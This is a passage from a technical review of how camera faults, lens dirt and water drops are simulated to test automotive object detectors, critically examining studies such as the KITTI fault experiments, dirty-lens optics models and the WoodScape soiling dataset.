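The damage from an error in the data link between camera and computer depends on which bit is wrong. In an uncompressed 12-bit value, an error in the lowest bit changes the brightness by one level, while an error in the highest bit changes it by 2,048, half the range. In a compressed picture, one wrong bit can garble everything decoded after it until the decoder resynchronizes. Testers should therefore corrupt the transmitted data and run it through the real decoder. Many links attach a checksum to each packet, so the receiver may drop a damaged line or frame instead of displaying it.

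How long a fault lasts affects the design of the test. The table gives typical durations, but a particular camera may behave differently.

| Fault | Injection point | Onset and duration |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong black level | Raw image | Drifts with temperature, or lasts as long as a wrong setting |
| Wrong lens-shading map | Raw image | Present in every frame |
| Wrong white balance | ISP | Can jump when the light changes, then lasts until the estimate recovers |
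| Wrong demosaicing, gamma or denoising | ISP | Abrupt when the setting loads, then permanent until a restart |
| Heavy compression | Finished picture | Comes and goes with the available data rate |
| Dead pixel | Raw image, before correction | Abrupt and permanent |
| Banding | Rows of the raw image | Lasts as long as the interference |
| Torn frame | Frame memory | Abrupt, often a single frame |
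| Stale frame | Frame memory | Abrupt, from one frame until a restart |
| Damaged link | Transmitted data | Abrupt, and may recur whenever a loose plug shakes |

Single images are enough to test a permanent fault, but an abrupt fault requires video because a tracker may follow an object through one bad frame and lose it after ten.

### A catalogue of camera failures

In *RGB Cameras Failures and Their Effects in Autonomous Driving Applications*, Ceccarelli and Secci (2022) used failure modes and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. They divided the camera into lens, body, colour filter, sensor and ISP, and described 26 failures. The method normally ends with a risk rating for each failure, but they had no data to support credible ones.

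The researchers excluded failures that produce no image or have no definite appearance, along with some very rare ones, and turned the rest into 130 settings. They applied these to KITTI street photographs and ran six car detectors on the results, counting a detection as correct only if its box had an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true box. Four detectors used a single camera, and two used a stereo pair in which only one camera was faulty.

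| Fault | Effect on average precision (AP) |
|---|---|
| Dead pixels | At most about 4 points lost (88% to 84%) |
| Banding | At most about 4 points lost (88% to 84%) |
| Lens flare | 87% to 60% for the least affected single-camera detector, 89% to 57% for the most affected |
| No colour filter | Below 10% for most detectors |
| No demosaicing | 0% for most detectors |
| No correction of colour fringes | More than half lost in some cases |

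The large loss from colour fringes is surprising, because a camera without this correction should show only the fringes of its own lens. In its sample setting, the study's code, published as *Python Image Failures*, enlarges the green channel by 1.8% and the blue channel by 4.4% relative to red. KITTI images are about 1,240 pixels wide, so green moves outwards by 11 pixels and blue by 27 at the left and right edges. In the earlier example of a lens with visible fringes, the colours differed by 0.2%, or about 1 pixel at the edges of an image this wide.

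The code adapts *kromo*, a filter written to make photographs look imperfect. Its color fringes are too wide to be plausible for a working car camera whose ISP has only skipped a correction. They also shift objects away from their labels. If a detector follows the green outline of a 50-pixel-wide car near the edge of the image, an 11-pixel shift reduces the IoU to 0.64, and the result counts as both a missed car and a false alarm.

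A better test would start by measuring a particular lens. *Chromatic Aberration Correction*, a guide to a tool in the OpenCV vision library, explains how to fit curves that move the red and blue outlines of printed discs onto the green ones. Applying those curves in reverse to a corrected picture would restore that lens's color fringes.

Some of the other results may also be artifacts of the simulation. To simulate missing demosaicing, the published code doubles the width and height of the picture, but a real raw image has as many pixels as the finished one. Ceccarelli and Secci explain that some detectors could not process the larger images. A detector that could process them would still score zero if it placed its boxes in the doubled picture and the test compared them with the original labels.

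The KITTI study simulated a missing colour filter by turning the picture grey. In a real camera, the ISP would still apply its white-balance gains to pixels that had all received the same unfiltered light, turning the picture purple. A score below 10% on grey pictures is also unexpectedly low, because Molloy and colleagues removed all colour in one of their settings and still found saturation among the three least harmful of the eight ISP steps they varied. The detectors in the KITTI study may have relied more on colour, since none had seen altered colours in training. An incompatible file format could also explain the low score, because one stereo detector failed to run on the grey pictures at all.

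The script for missing noise reduction rounds random numbers to whole numbers before multiplying the picture by them, so it does not produce camera noise. On a typical PC, this leaves about 68% of the colour values unchanged, sets 14% to zero and doubles another 14%. Results above 255 start again from zero. The picture looks more like the output of a sensor full of broken pixels than like grain.

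Banding may have seemed harmless because the simulated stripes were too faint. The code's comments suggest blending them in at a strength of 2% or 5%, which can change a pixel by at most 5 or 13 brightness levels. If the study used these values, strong interference at night could do far more damage than the stripes it tested.

### Faults during a simulated drive

Ceccarelli and Secci also put the faults into CARLA, a driving simulator. A trained driving agent received images of 384 by 160 pixels from one front camera, along with the car's speed, and planned the next stretch of its path. It had to reach a destination without a collision before time ran out. They ran 150 drives with a fault-free camera and 150 with each of 17 faults, for a total of 2,700 drives and about 80 hours of simulated driving. Each fault was present in every frame, so the drives do not show how the agent would react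 to a sudden fault.

*Python Image Failures* lists the success rates, including those for some other faults. The table gives the results for the longest routes, which had several turns.

| Fault | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| Banding | 90% |
| 1 dead pixel | 90% |
| 50 dead pixels | 80% |
| 200 dead pixels | 74% |
| 1,000 dead pixels | 74% |
| 3 dead lines | 68% |
| 5 dead lines | 52% |
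| 10 dead lines | 70% |
| No demosaicing | 78% |
| No colour filter | 74% |
| Colour fringes, without added blur | 52% |

Dead pixels hardly affected the detectors but apparently made the agent fail more often, even though its training had included images with missing pixels. Each success rate comes from 50 routes, so the drop from 90% to 74% means eight more failures and could partly be chance. The drop to 52% with five dead lines is too large to be chance alone. Ten dead lines did less harm than five, perhaps because their position matters as much as their number.

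The two tests also damaged different shares of the image. Five hundred dead pixels cover about 0.1% of a KITTI image, while 200 cover 0.3% of the agent's much smaller one. If a real two-megapixel camera's image were shrunk to the agent's input size, one input pixel would turn black only if about 33 neighbouring sensor pixels failed. The result is weak evidence about isolated dead pixels, but better evidence that a good detector score does not guarantee safe driving, since an agent also has to judge the shape of the road, and each steering error changes the next camera image.

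Most collisions happened during turns. On straight roads, the agent finished 12% of the routes even with a completely black image, because the car drove ahead and met no obstacle. A success rate on easy routes can therefore make a dangerous fault look tolerable. In a few drives, the agent avoided a collision by stopping but never set off again, which the test counted as a timeout failure.

### Wider lists of faults

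A larger benchmark, published in 2024, includes sixteen faults, each at five severity levels. Five concern the lens and sensor, including fog and a damaged focus motor. Eight concern the image signal processor (ISP): too little or too much black-level correction, and faults in lens shading, white balance, bad-pixel correction, demosaicing, gamma and colour conversion. The last three are circuit-board faults affecting synchronisation, memory and the cable. The benchmark's results cover twelve object detectors on the COCO and BDD100K datasets.

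Faults that changed colours did the most harm. Detectors that scored well on clean images were not always robust, and existing methods for making them more robust helped only a little. Detectors based on transformers, a newer type of network, were less likely to miss objects than the other designs.

These findings depend on how strong the benchmark made each fault. COCO and BDD100K contain images that have already been processed, so the benchmark could only approximate faults that occur early in the image signal processor (ISP). The results are useful for choosing which faults to examine more closely on a real camera. They cannot show that a colour fault is more dangerous than a stale frame, because that also depends on how often each occurs and how long it lasts.

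At the University of Warwick, Li, Chan and colleagues (2022) classified 30 noise factors in *Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors and Impact on Object Detection*, using "noise" for anything that disturbs a camera's output, including an obstruction. They simulated two factors that are always present, obstruction and distortion by the windscreen, first separately and then together. The combined loss did not equal the sum of the separate losses. The satellite tests of blur and noise gave a similar result, so testers who simulate faults one at a time should also try the likely combinations.

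Later work has moved towards measuring these factors on real sensors. TechWorks' *Report on noise factor analysis* (2026) analyses data from winter road tests of cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and describes new laboratory methods for testing noise factors.

### Telling a fault from a different tuning

Image signal processors (ISPs) have tens to hundreds of adjustable settings, which engineers usually choose by eye, so two working cameras can turn the same raw image into quite different pictures. A gamma power of 0.6 may be intended in one manufacturer's camera but a fault in another's. Testers therefore have to define the correct settings for a camera before they can call a change a defect.

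Changing the settings of an image signal processor (ISP) can improve detection. In *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (2019), adjusting the sharpness changed the number of correctly detected pedestrians by between −3% and +14%, and adjusting the contrast changed it by between −10% and +10%. Molloy and colleagues cite two studies in which ISPs tuned for a detector beat expert tuning by 30% or more. Those gains came from fitting the ISP to the detector, so they do not mean that the expert's settings were faulty.

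To measure the effect of tuning, Molloy and colleagues took 580 raw images of cars, cyclists and pedestrians with three cameras. They processed them with a software ISP, varied one of eight steps at a time and ran 14 detectors on the results. Accuracy fell gradually as the settings moved away from the default. Over the ranges they tested, contrast did the most harm, followed by sharpening, noise reduction and gamma. The choice of demosaicing method mattered least.

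Detection worsened earlier and more severely for small objects than for large ones, and most of the additional errors were missed objects. With stronger noise reduction, which blurs the picture, the AP lost to missed objects rose from 17.8 to 21 points for YOLOv5m and from 24.7 to 39.7 for Faster R-CNN. The average confidence of the remaining boxes went up, probably because the detectors had stopped reporting the difficult objects. A system that checks for falling confidence would therefore not detect this kind of damage.

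These detectors had been trained on COCO, whose photographs come from many cameras and ISPs. A detector trained on a single car camera could be more sensitive to an unfamiliar ISP. *RAWild* and a study by Blasinski and colleagues also report accuracy losses from mismatches between training and test images. Neither tests replacing one manufacturer's finished ISP with another's, as happens when a car maker changes its camera supplier.

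Training on varied processing can reduce this sensitivity. Molloy and colleagues trained two Faster R-CNN detectors, one on images with the default settings and the other on images with many extreme settings. The second detected small objects better throughout, by more than 5% at the most extreme contrast, but under heavy noise reduction its accuracy began to fall at the same setting and at the same rate as the first's. They do not describe a separate set of test scenes, so the benefit on unfamiliar streets could be smaller. All the images were taken in daylight, so the study did not measure how a change of ISP affects detection at night, when noise reduction and gamma alter the picture most.

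## Simulating dirt and water on the lens

Engineers use the term "soiling" for mud, water and any other matter on a camera's lens or its protective cover. Soiling forms a different pattern each time, whereas faulty electronics often damage every frame in the same way. A car's wide-angle parking cameras collect a lot of it because the tyres throw mud and water at them. To simulate soiling, a tester has to know how matter on the glass appears in an image focused on the street, and how it changes from frame to frame.

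### A speck becomes a wide, faint patch

Pasting a sharp black dot onto the picture is the wrong way to simulate a small speck of dirt on the lens, because a real speck is almost invisible. A lens collects the light from each point in the scene over its whole opening, and a speck on the front glass blocks only part of that light. If the opening is 2 millimetres wide and the speck is 0.2 millimetres wide, the speck covers (0.2/2)², or 1%, of the opening's area, so the sensor still receives 99% of the light from any point behind it. After an ordinary gamma curve, a grey of 128 falls by about 0.6 of a brightness level.

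The speck's effect is faint but covers a large area. If the front glass is 10 millimetres from the 2-millimetre opening and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, the speck dims a patch about 1,000 × 2/10 = 200 pixels wide. The patch has the shape of the opening, whatever the shape of the speck, and is evenly dim except near its rim.

Only matter wider than the opening can black out part of the view. On the same lens, an opaque splash 3 millimetres wide leaves a black centre about 100 pixels wide. The image gradually returns to full brightness across a border of about 200 pixels around that centre.

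NASA Tech Briefs' *Model of Image Artifacts From Dust Particles* (2008) describes a dust simulator for testing machine-vision programs, which Reg Willson of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory based on this geometry. For each pixel, it adds up the shares of light that the specks block and multiplies the pixel's brightness by the share that remains. The simulated patches resembled those in real photographs of a white target taken with three different opening sizes. A narrower opening makes the patches smaller and darker. With a 1-millimetre opening, the speck in the example would block 4% of the light over a patch 100 pixels wide. Willson left out the light that dust scatters into the image, which can matter more than the light it blocks.

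### Measuring a real dirty lens

Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe both effects in one equation:

image = T × scene + c × B

T is the transmission map, the share of light that gets through the dirt at each pixel. B is a map of how strongly the dirt scatters light, and c is the total light falling on the lens from all directions. The lens opening has already blurred both maps, but the scene stays sharp, so fine detail remains wherever T is above zero.

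Suppose T is 0.7, the scattered light is 0.1, and pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white surface at 1 becomes 0.8 and a dark one at 0.1 becomes 0.17, so the contrast between them falls from 10:1 to less than 5:1. If the scattered light grows fourfold, the white surface clips at 1, the dark one rises to 0.47, and the contrast is only about 2:1. A fourfold change is realistic, since Gu and colleagues' estimates of c differed by that factor between two photographs taken through the same dirty lens. A test that uses one overlay for every scene cannot reproduce this variation.

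They measured T and B for a lens with house dust and fingerprints on it:

1. They photographed a sheet of black and white stripes through the dirty lens, at 16 random positions of the sheet.
2. At each pixel, they found the darkest value in the 16 photographs. A black stripe sends out almost no light, so this value is the scattered light, B.
3. They subtracted it from the brightest value at the same pixel, which left T.

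To check the idea, they projected a checkerboard instead of printed stripes. With half of the projector's pixels lit, the dirt should scatter half as much light as under a fully white projection. The brightest and darkest values should then add up to the fully white picture, and their sum matched it to within 0.6%.

Dirt can also be measured without a test pattern. Over many frames of video, every part of the picture should have about the same average contrast, so a region with less contrast must have lower transmission. Gu and colleagues recovered maps of both transmission and scattered light from a five-minute video of 7,200 frames. They wanted to remove dirt from photographs, but a tester can use the same equation in reverse to add the measured dirt to clean, labelled images. This is best done in linear light, before adding sensor noise, because the scattered light brings its own photon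 noise.

The equation assumes that light reaches the lens fairly evenly. Dust scatters light mostly forwards, so dirt in front of a bright sky glows more than dirt in front of a hedge. Gu and colleagues correct for this by adding a share of the local scene brightness to c, but they choose the share by trial and error. The method fails in direct sun because reflections inside the lens add strongly directional flare. Low sun on a dirty lens is one of the most important conditions to include in a driving test, and simulating it probably requires a rendered scene. *Dirty Glass* (2007), by the same group, gives a formula that renderers can use for the light scattered by a thin layer of dust, dirt or grease.

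### Pasted overlays

Most dirt simulators put a texture over a finished picture. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) draws each grain of dust as a bell-curve dip in brightness with a random width, shape and depth. This is much better than a black dot, but the random widths are unrealistic because the lens opening gives all small specks on the same glass nearly the same width. Real specks also produce patches with flat centres, which a bell curve doesn't have.

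Occluded nuScenes is a larger and more recent example of compositing. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, added four kinds of soiling and damage to nuScenes, a driving dataset with six cameras per car. They adapted the dirt and water effects from the code of Baris and colleagues. For dirt, the formula is

new value = old value + α × (M₀ + M₁ + M₂), limited to the range 0 to 255

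where the three M are layers of dirt patches that the program scales, rotates and places at random. The opacity α runs from 0.1 for light dirt to 0.3 for heavy dirt, and the density of the patches changes too.

Real dirt blocks a fraction of the light from the scene and adds scattered light, whereas this formula only adds to or subtracts from pixel values. For example, a film that lets 70% of the light through and scatters none changes finished pixel values of 200 and 50 to 170 and 43 under an ordinary gamma curve. Subtracting 30 from both gives 170 and 20, which makes the dark pixel far too dark. Kumar and colleagues make the patches stronger over bright regions, which helps on average, but a pedestrian in dark clothes in front of a bright wall still loses about as much brightness as the wall.

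The severity levels are also unevenly spaced. Kumar and colleagues measured the average drop in structural similarity (SSIM) from the clean pictures. Dirt lowered it by 0.43, 0.73 and 0.88 at the three levels, so the heaviest dirt leaves little of the picture's structure. The water effect, which smears the picture and blends droplets over it, lowered it by 0.28, 0.29 and 0.45, so its two lower levels are almost equally strong.

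A milder haze was simulated by taking the outlines of real soiling from the WoodScape dataset, softening them and blurring the image inside. This lowered SSIM by 0.074, compared with 0.34 for a scratch overlay.

Kumar and colleagues then tested three networks that combine several views into a map seen from above. SimpleBEV's IoU for vehicles fell from 47.4% to 34.3%, BEVCar's mIoU for map features fell from 70.9% to 60.1%, and BEVFusion's mAP for 3D object detection fell from 56.6% to 48.6%. The published comparison can't show which network handles dirt best, because the tasks and scores differ and the results aren't separated by kind or level of soiling. Kumar and colleagues checked the realism of the pictures by eye and acknowledge that the pictures only approximate real soiling.

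### Refraction through water drops

Water needs a different method because a drop bends light more than it blocks it. A drop on a windscreen works as a small, strong lens and shows a shrunken, upside-down view of its surroundings. von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann (2018), in *Rendering Physically Correct Raindrops on Windshields for Robustness Verification*, compute this view from an ordinary street photograph:

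1. They use the distance of every pixel, from a stereo camera for example, to turn the photograph into a cloud of coloured points in space.
2. They place drops on a tilted plane, each with the shape of a slice cut off a sphere. The drop meets the glass at an angle of about 87 degrees.
3. For each pixel that a drop covers, they send a ray from the camera into the drop and bend it by Snell's law, the standard rule for refraction.
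4. They find where the ray leaves the drop and bend it again. Near the top of the drop, some rays reflect off the inner surface and hit the road instead, which gives real drops their dark upper edge.
5. They find the point in the cloud that lies closest to the ray and copy its colour.
6. They blur the drops with a disc, since the camera is focused on the street.

The paper's formula for the height of a drop uses the diameter of the base instead of the radius. A simulator rebuilt from this formula would make every drop twice as tall as it should be. The correct height for a slice of a sphere is the base radius times the tangent of half the contact angle.

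To check the reconstruction, von Bernuth and colleagues rendered a whole image from the point cloud without any drops. It matched the original with a PSNR of 30.5 decibels, with the main errors along object edges. They then added drops to 450 KITTI images and ran a detector that ranked fourth on that dataset at the time. Its overall mAP fell only from 81.8% to 80.6%. Its score fell by 0.9 points for cars and by 4.0 points for pedestrians, from 55.2% to 51.2%, as expected if drops mostly hide small objects.

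The small loss is weak evidence about the effect of a wet lens. In the sample picture, the windscreen is 30 centimetres from the camera and a typical drop is 3 millimetres wide. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a 2-millimetre opening, such a drop covers about 10 pixels and its edges blur over about 7. The same drop on the front glass of the lens, 10 millimetres from the opening, would cover about 300 pixels, with edges 200 pixels wide. At that distance, some of the light for each pixel passes through the drop and some passes beside it, so the simulation has to trace rays from many points across the opening and average them, instead of tracing a single ray per pixel.

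Faster methods model less of the geometry. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) stores each drop's refraction in a small texture. The red and green values encode the direction in which the light bends, and the blue value encodes the drop's thickness. A graphics card can look these values up quickly and merge drops that touch. *Raindrops on Windshield* (2021) does not simulate refraction. It draws each drop as a circle, an egg or a shape made of two curves, softens the outline, fills the shape with a crop of the image around the drop, and darkens the edge.

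The outline matters because few drops on a tilted pane are round. Roser, Kurz and Geiger found that Bézier curves, which are smooth curves defined by a few control points, fit real drops much better than slices of a sphere do. *Clarity Amidst Blur* (Eberhardt, Brühl and colleagues, 2025) builds on such shapes and pays particular attention to large drops, which earlier work had mostly ignored. Its program scatters random points on the lens and joins them with Bézier curves to form an outline. A classifier then determines which of two visual cases applies inside the drop, and separate rules imitate how large drops block the lens.

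Eberhardt and colleagues compared their simulated drops with real photographs from a stereo dataset of clear and soiled images. Their method had a smaller mean squared error than earlier methods and a competitive SSIM. But mean squared error tends to favour blurry pictures, because blurring avoids large errors, so the low error is weak evidence of realism. Training the detector YOLOv7 with simulated drops also made it more robust, especially behind large drops.

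NRTK, a general test software package, also includes water drops as a ready-made test condition in its *Water Droplets Simulation Module*. The stated reason is that drops distort the image in irregular, unpredictable places, and such distortions are rare in training data.

### Generated dirt with its own labels

Mud's texture has no simple formula, so some researchers let a network learn it from photographs. *Let's Get Dirty* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2019) used this approach to make training images for a soiling detector, a network that marks the dirty parts of a picture so that the car can clean its camera. Collecting real images means repeatedly dirtying a lens and driving around. People then have to outline dirt that has no clear edge.

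Their first method uses CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn clean pictures into dirty ones from two unmatched collections of photographs. A second network turns the result back, and training pushes the round trip to return the original picture. CycleGAN changes the whole picture, though, including the street beside the dirt. Uřičář and colleagues limit the change in four steps:

1. CycleGAN makes a dirty version of a clean picture at a quarter of its width and height.
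2. A segmentation network, trained on hand-drawn outlines from WoodScape, marks the dirt in that version.
3. A blur softens the mask, so that its values run from 0 (clean) to 1 (dirty), and another network enlarges the mask and the dirty picture to full size.
4. The program takes the dirty picture where the mask is 1 and the original where it is 0, and mixes the two in between.

The mask also serves as the label. In a sample of the pictures, the mask matched hand-drawn labels with an mIoU of 93.2%. The method works poorly for water, whose appearance depends on the scene behind it. An extended version, DirtyGAN, learns the shapes of dirt separately and blends two known shapes into a new one. CycleGAN then changes only the pixels inside the new shape.

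Adding 8,000 generated pictures to 8,000 real ones raised the soiling detector's accuracy on 2,000 real test images from 73.95% to 91.71%. The "18%" improvement in the paper's abstract refers to this gain of about 18 percentage points. Flipping the real pictures and changing their contrast raised accuracy by only about 5 points. The paper doesn't state whether the generator's training images were separate from the test images, and any overlap would inflate the result.

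The detector trained only on generated pictures reached 47.41%. People without experience of soiling couldn't tell the generated pictures from real ones, but the two evidently differed in ways that affected the network.

Uřičář and colleagues also tested how generated dirt affects the segmentation of street scenes. They trained the network DeepLabV3+ on clean or soiled pictures and tested each version on both. The scores are mIoU in per cent.

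| Dataset and training pictures | Clean test pictures | Soiled test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| WoodScape, clean | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| WoodScape, soiled | 52.1 | 48.2 |
| Cityscapes, clean | 38.1 | 26.6 |
| Cityscapes, soiled | 35.5 | 38.0 |

Dirt lowered the ordinary network's score on WoodScape by 21.8 points. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because the labels describe the street behind the mud. Suppose road fills half of an image, opaque mud covers a fifth of the road and a fifth of the rest, and the network labels all the mud "not road". Its mIoU is 0.82 even if it labels every visible pixel correctly. Reporting scores for covered and uncovered pixels separately would show whether mud also reduces accuracy in the clean areas.

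Training on soiled pictures recovered most of the lost performance, but on Cityscapes the retrained network scored higher on soiled pictures than on clean ones. Dirt can't add information about a street, so the network may have learned to use traces left by the generator that real mud wouldn't contain.

Newer image generators have a similar problem. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework for Interpretable Camera Lens Soiling Severity Estimation* (2026) used Stable Diffusion to paint dirt into masks that specify how transparent the dirt should be. Some regions marked as transparent looked opaque. Adding these pictures to the training data of a network that rates soiling made its ratings of real video less accurate.

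### Dirt that stays and water that moves

Mud dries quickly and then stays in the same place in the image, while water and cleaning foam move. A simulation of mud therefore has to use the same mud layer throughout a video. If it drew a new layer for every frame, and each layer had a 20% chance of hiding a pedestrian, the chance of hiding her for ten frames in a row would be about one in ten million. A fixed splash of mud hides her for as long as she stays behind it. That can be a long time, because if she and the car are on course to collide at steady speeds, she stays in the same direction from the car until they meet.

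The dirt layer can still change slowly. Mud turns paler as it dries, so it should scatter more light while its outline stays the same. *Let's See Clearly* (2021) trains a program to restore hidden parts of a frame from neighbouring frames, using synthetic videos that approximate how contaminants affect light. Such a program depends on the street moving behind the dirt, so a test with new dirt in every frame would make its task too easy.

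*Video Waterdrop Removal via Spatio-Temporal Fusion in Driving Scenes* (2023) places 150 to 400 water drops on the first frame, then moves each one slightly in a random direction from frame to frame to imitate wind and the movement of the car. According to the paper, evaporation also lets some fully hidden regions show through again. Random steps make the drops tremble in place, whereas real drops tend to run down the glass or with the wind. In *I Can See Clearly Now*, how far a drop slips depends on its diameter, so large drops can run while small ones stay put.

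A test should include a separate sequence for lens cleaning. Some cars spray the lens with water, and others shake it clean with ultrasound. After a spray, foam and drops may obscure the view for a while. The sequence should include these frames, since the detector could fail during cleaning even if it worked when the lens was dirty.

The car also has to decide when to clean the lens. *A Static-to-Temporal Framework* rates the severity of soiling from its opacity, its position and its worst patches. The paper tests these ratings on 50,458 real frames from trucks, in 522 groups of consecutive frames that already had severity labels from 1 to 5. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the labels, compared with 0.32 for a rating based only on the dirty area. Simulators that set severity by the number of patches are likely to share the area rating's weakness. The full rating gives most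 weight to the centre of the image, which would suit a parking camera poorly if children tend to appear at the edge.

Ratings of single frames jump about as the background changes, even when the dirt doesn't. The researchers made videos of 32 frames, each with one fixed layer of generated dirt over a moving street, and used them to train a filter:

new rating = (1 − α) × previous rating + α × rating of the current frame

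The filter could set α between 0.05 and 0.40 for each frame. On the real videos it halved the jitter, but α stayed close to 0.25, and a filter fixed at that value worked about as well. With α at 0.25, the filter needs eight frames to cover 90% of the change after a sudden splash, or about a quarter of a second at 30 frames per second. The training videos contained no splashes, so the filter could not learn to respond faster to them. The researchers acknowledge that it may lag when soiling changes abruptly. Simulated videos in which mud lands halfway through would be easy to make and would show how long the lag lasts.

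A tester could find how much dirt makes cleaning necessary by borrowing a search method from robotics. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) tests programs that work out a robot's position from its camera images. The search starts with one condition in which the program's position error stays within a chosen limit and one in which it exceeds that limit. It then tests the midpoint and keeps halving the interval until it is narrow enough. In fog at night, changing the visibility by 3 metres raised one program's error 93-fold. Testing only a few fixed levels could easily miss such a jump.

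Their software can also add dirt, whose strength depends on the number of particles. The search is less reliable with dirt than with fog, because 40 particles in the middle of the view may do more harm than 80 near the edge. The tester would have to repeat the search with many random layouts and report the spread of the results.

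## Datasets of soiled lenses

The most direct way to check simulated dirt is to compare it with photographs taken through real dirt. Few collections of such photographs exist, and the best known is meant for training soiling detectors, so people outlined the dirt in its images. Measuring how an object detector fails behind the dirt instead requires labels for the cars, pedestrians and cyclists in the scene, and preferably a picture of the same scene without the dirt.

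Mud in one corner of a picture may disturb detections elsewhere, because a neural network's output at one place can depend on pixels far away. Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019), in *SoilingNet*, knew of no research on how networks react to partly soiled pictures. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) criticises early soiling research for the same gap.

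### What WoodScape contains

The best-known soiled images are part of *WoodScape* (Yogamani, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a larger driving dataset. Four one-megapixel fisheye cameras, each with a 190-degree horizontal view, cover the car's surroundings from the outside of its body, where no windscreen protects them. *SoilingNet* describes a collection of 76,448 images, made by taking every tenth frame from short video recordings. Of these, 5,000 are public.

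Annotators drew coarse polygons around the dirt. The public labels have four classes. *Ensemble-based Semi-supervised Learning to Improve Noisy Soiling Annotations in Autonomous Driving* (Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues, 2021) defines them by what a person can see. The pixel shares come from the analysis of the public images in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025).

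| Class | What a person can see | Share of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | The scene without any dirt | 39% |
| Transparent | A blurred scene with recognisable objects | 12% |
| Semi-transparent | Background colours, but no recognisable objects | 19% |
| Opaque | Nothing behind the dirt | 30% |

These classes depend on the scene as well as on the dirt. An annotator could call the light-scattering film from the earlier example transparent in one picture and semi-transparent in another, where more light hits the lens. A simulator sets the share of light that the dirt lets through, but no fixed share separates one class from another. Even water counts as opaque if it distorts the view beyond recognition.

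*WoodScape* also labels road users and road surfaces in about 10,000 images. But *TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) states that its soiled images, some of which are in *WoodScape*, have no labels for tasks other than soiling detection. A tester can therefore run an object detector on them but can't score the result.

### Finding dirt tile by tile

SoilingNet divides an image of 1,280 by 800 pixels into tiles 64 pixels wide and checks each one for opaque or transparent dirt. This takes less computing power than tracing the dirt's exact outline, and a car has little to spare. SoilingNet detected at least 98.9% of the dirty tiles on every camera, but only 59 to 71% of the tiles it reported were dirty. False alarms waste the cleaning system's water, which comes from a tank that someone has to refill.

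The published results for whole images contradict each other. One table contains 64,042 predictions, 99.8% of them correct, although the test set had only 15,291 images. Another gives a detection rate of at most 58%, with false alarms on about 14% of clean images. The 99.8% figure may include training images. In the same set of results, a network trained only on front and rear cameras classified 30% of clean images as soiled when the test included the side cameras, so a soiling detector evidently learns the usual view as well as the dirt.

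Das and colleagues used larger tiles, with only four rows of four in each image. Their network also gives more information about each tile by estimating its coverage, which is the share of its pixels that belongs to each of four classes. If a tile is 47% clear, 5% transparent, 13% semi-transparent and 35% opaque, a network that outputs only the largest class would label it clear, although dirt covers more than half of it.

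The root-mean-square error between true and estimated coverage was about 0.10 for each class. In an image of 1,280 by 800 pixels, each tile has 64,000 pixels, so an error of 0.10 corresponds to 6,400 pixels. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 pixels tall would take up only 4,000. Coverage on this grid is detailed enough to determine when a lens needs cleaning, but too coarse to show which objects the dirt hides.

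The network often misclassified clouds and sun glare as opaque dirt. Anyone who uses a soiling detector to judge simulated dirt should therefore also run it on clean pictures with clouds and glare, to measure how often it detects dirt that isn't there.

### Leaked sequences and wrong labels

Most of the 5,000 public images come in sequences of seven or eight consecutive frames from the same camera. Beránek and colleagues found that the original division into 4,000 training and 1,000 test images splits these sequences. Mud stays in the same place from frame to frame, so a network can recognise a splash that was labelled in its training images. If the frames were divided at random, almost every test image would have a near-copy in the training set. The overlap must raise test scores, but Beránek and colleagues don't report the same network's score on both divisions, so the size of the effect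 is unknown.

The private data may have a similar problem. Das and colleagues took frames half a second apart and found that flipping and recolouring the training images, which usually helps, lowered the network's score on the validation images. They suspect that the network was memorising the images because the scenes varied too little. Memorising would raise the validation score if the training and validation sets contained near-copies of the same images.

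The new division keeps each sequence together, with 4,503 images for training and 497 for testing. At seven or eight frames per sequence, the test set has only about 65 sequences, so a few unusual splashes can noticeably change a score. It is also easier than the collection as a whole. According to the paper's pixel counts, 62% of the test pixels are clear, compared with 38% overall. The two classes that annotators confuse most, transparent and semi-transparent, cover 15% of the test pixels and 32% of all pixels. (The paper's table calls this part the validation set, but its pixel count matches the 497 test images.)

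Beránek and colleagues also checked the labels by eye and found three kinds of fault:

- 685 images have plainly wrong labels, such as an outline that breaks off in the middle of the dirt.
- Another 519 have ambiguous labels, mostly where transparent dirt shades into semi-transparent.
- About 1,375 have inconsistent labels, with the same scene marked transparent in one image and semi-transparent in another.

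If the groups don't overlap, just over half of the public images have a fault. The plainly wrong ones matter most to anyone copying real dirt shapes into a simulator, because a broken outline would produce a mud splash with an unnaturally straight edge.

An expert removed images with faulty labels from the training set in three steps. Removing those with wrong or ambiguous labels hardly changed the accuracy of five segmentation networks. Also removing those with inconsistent labels left only a third of the original training pixels, and most of the networks did worse. But the test labels were not corrected, so a network trained on better labels could be penalized for correct predictions.

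### Comparing 94.0% with 87.4%

The best network in Beránek and colleagues' main comparison, FPNet, classified 94.0% of the pixels correctly. They compare this with 87.4% for TiledSoilingNet and conclude that segmentation works better than tiles. They acknowledge that the comparison is indirect because the datasets differ, but the two percentages also measure different things.

| | TiledSoilingNet | FPNet |
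|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.4% | 94.0% |
| One answer | The largest class in a sixteenth of the image | The class of one pixel |
| Dataset | 105,987 images, mostly private | 5,000 public images |
| Clear share of the test | 67% of tiles | 62% of pixels |

Das and colleagues divide each image into 16 tiles. Beránek and colleagues misread the tiles as 4 by 4 pixels, which would make them almost as fine as a pixel map. At that size, a one-megapixel image would contain 62,500 tiles, so the 187,298 tiles in Das and colleagues' results would come from three images instead of about 11,700.

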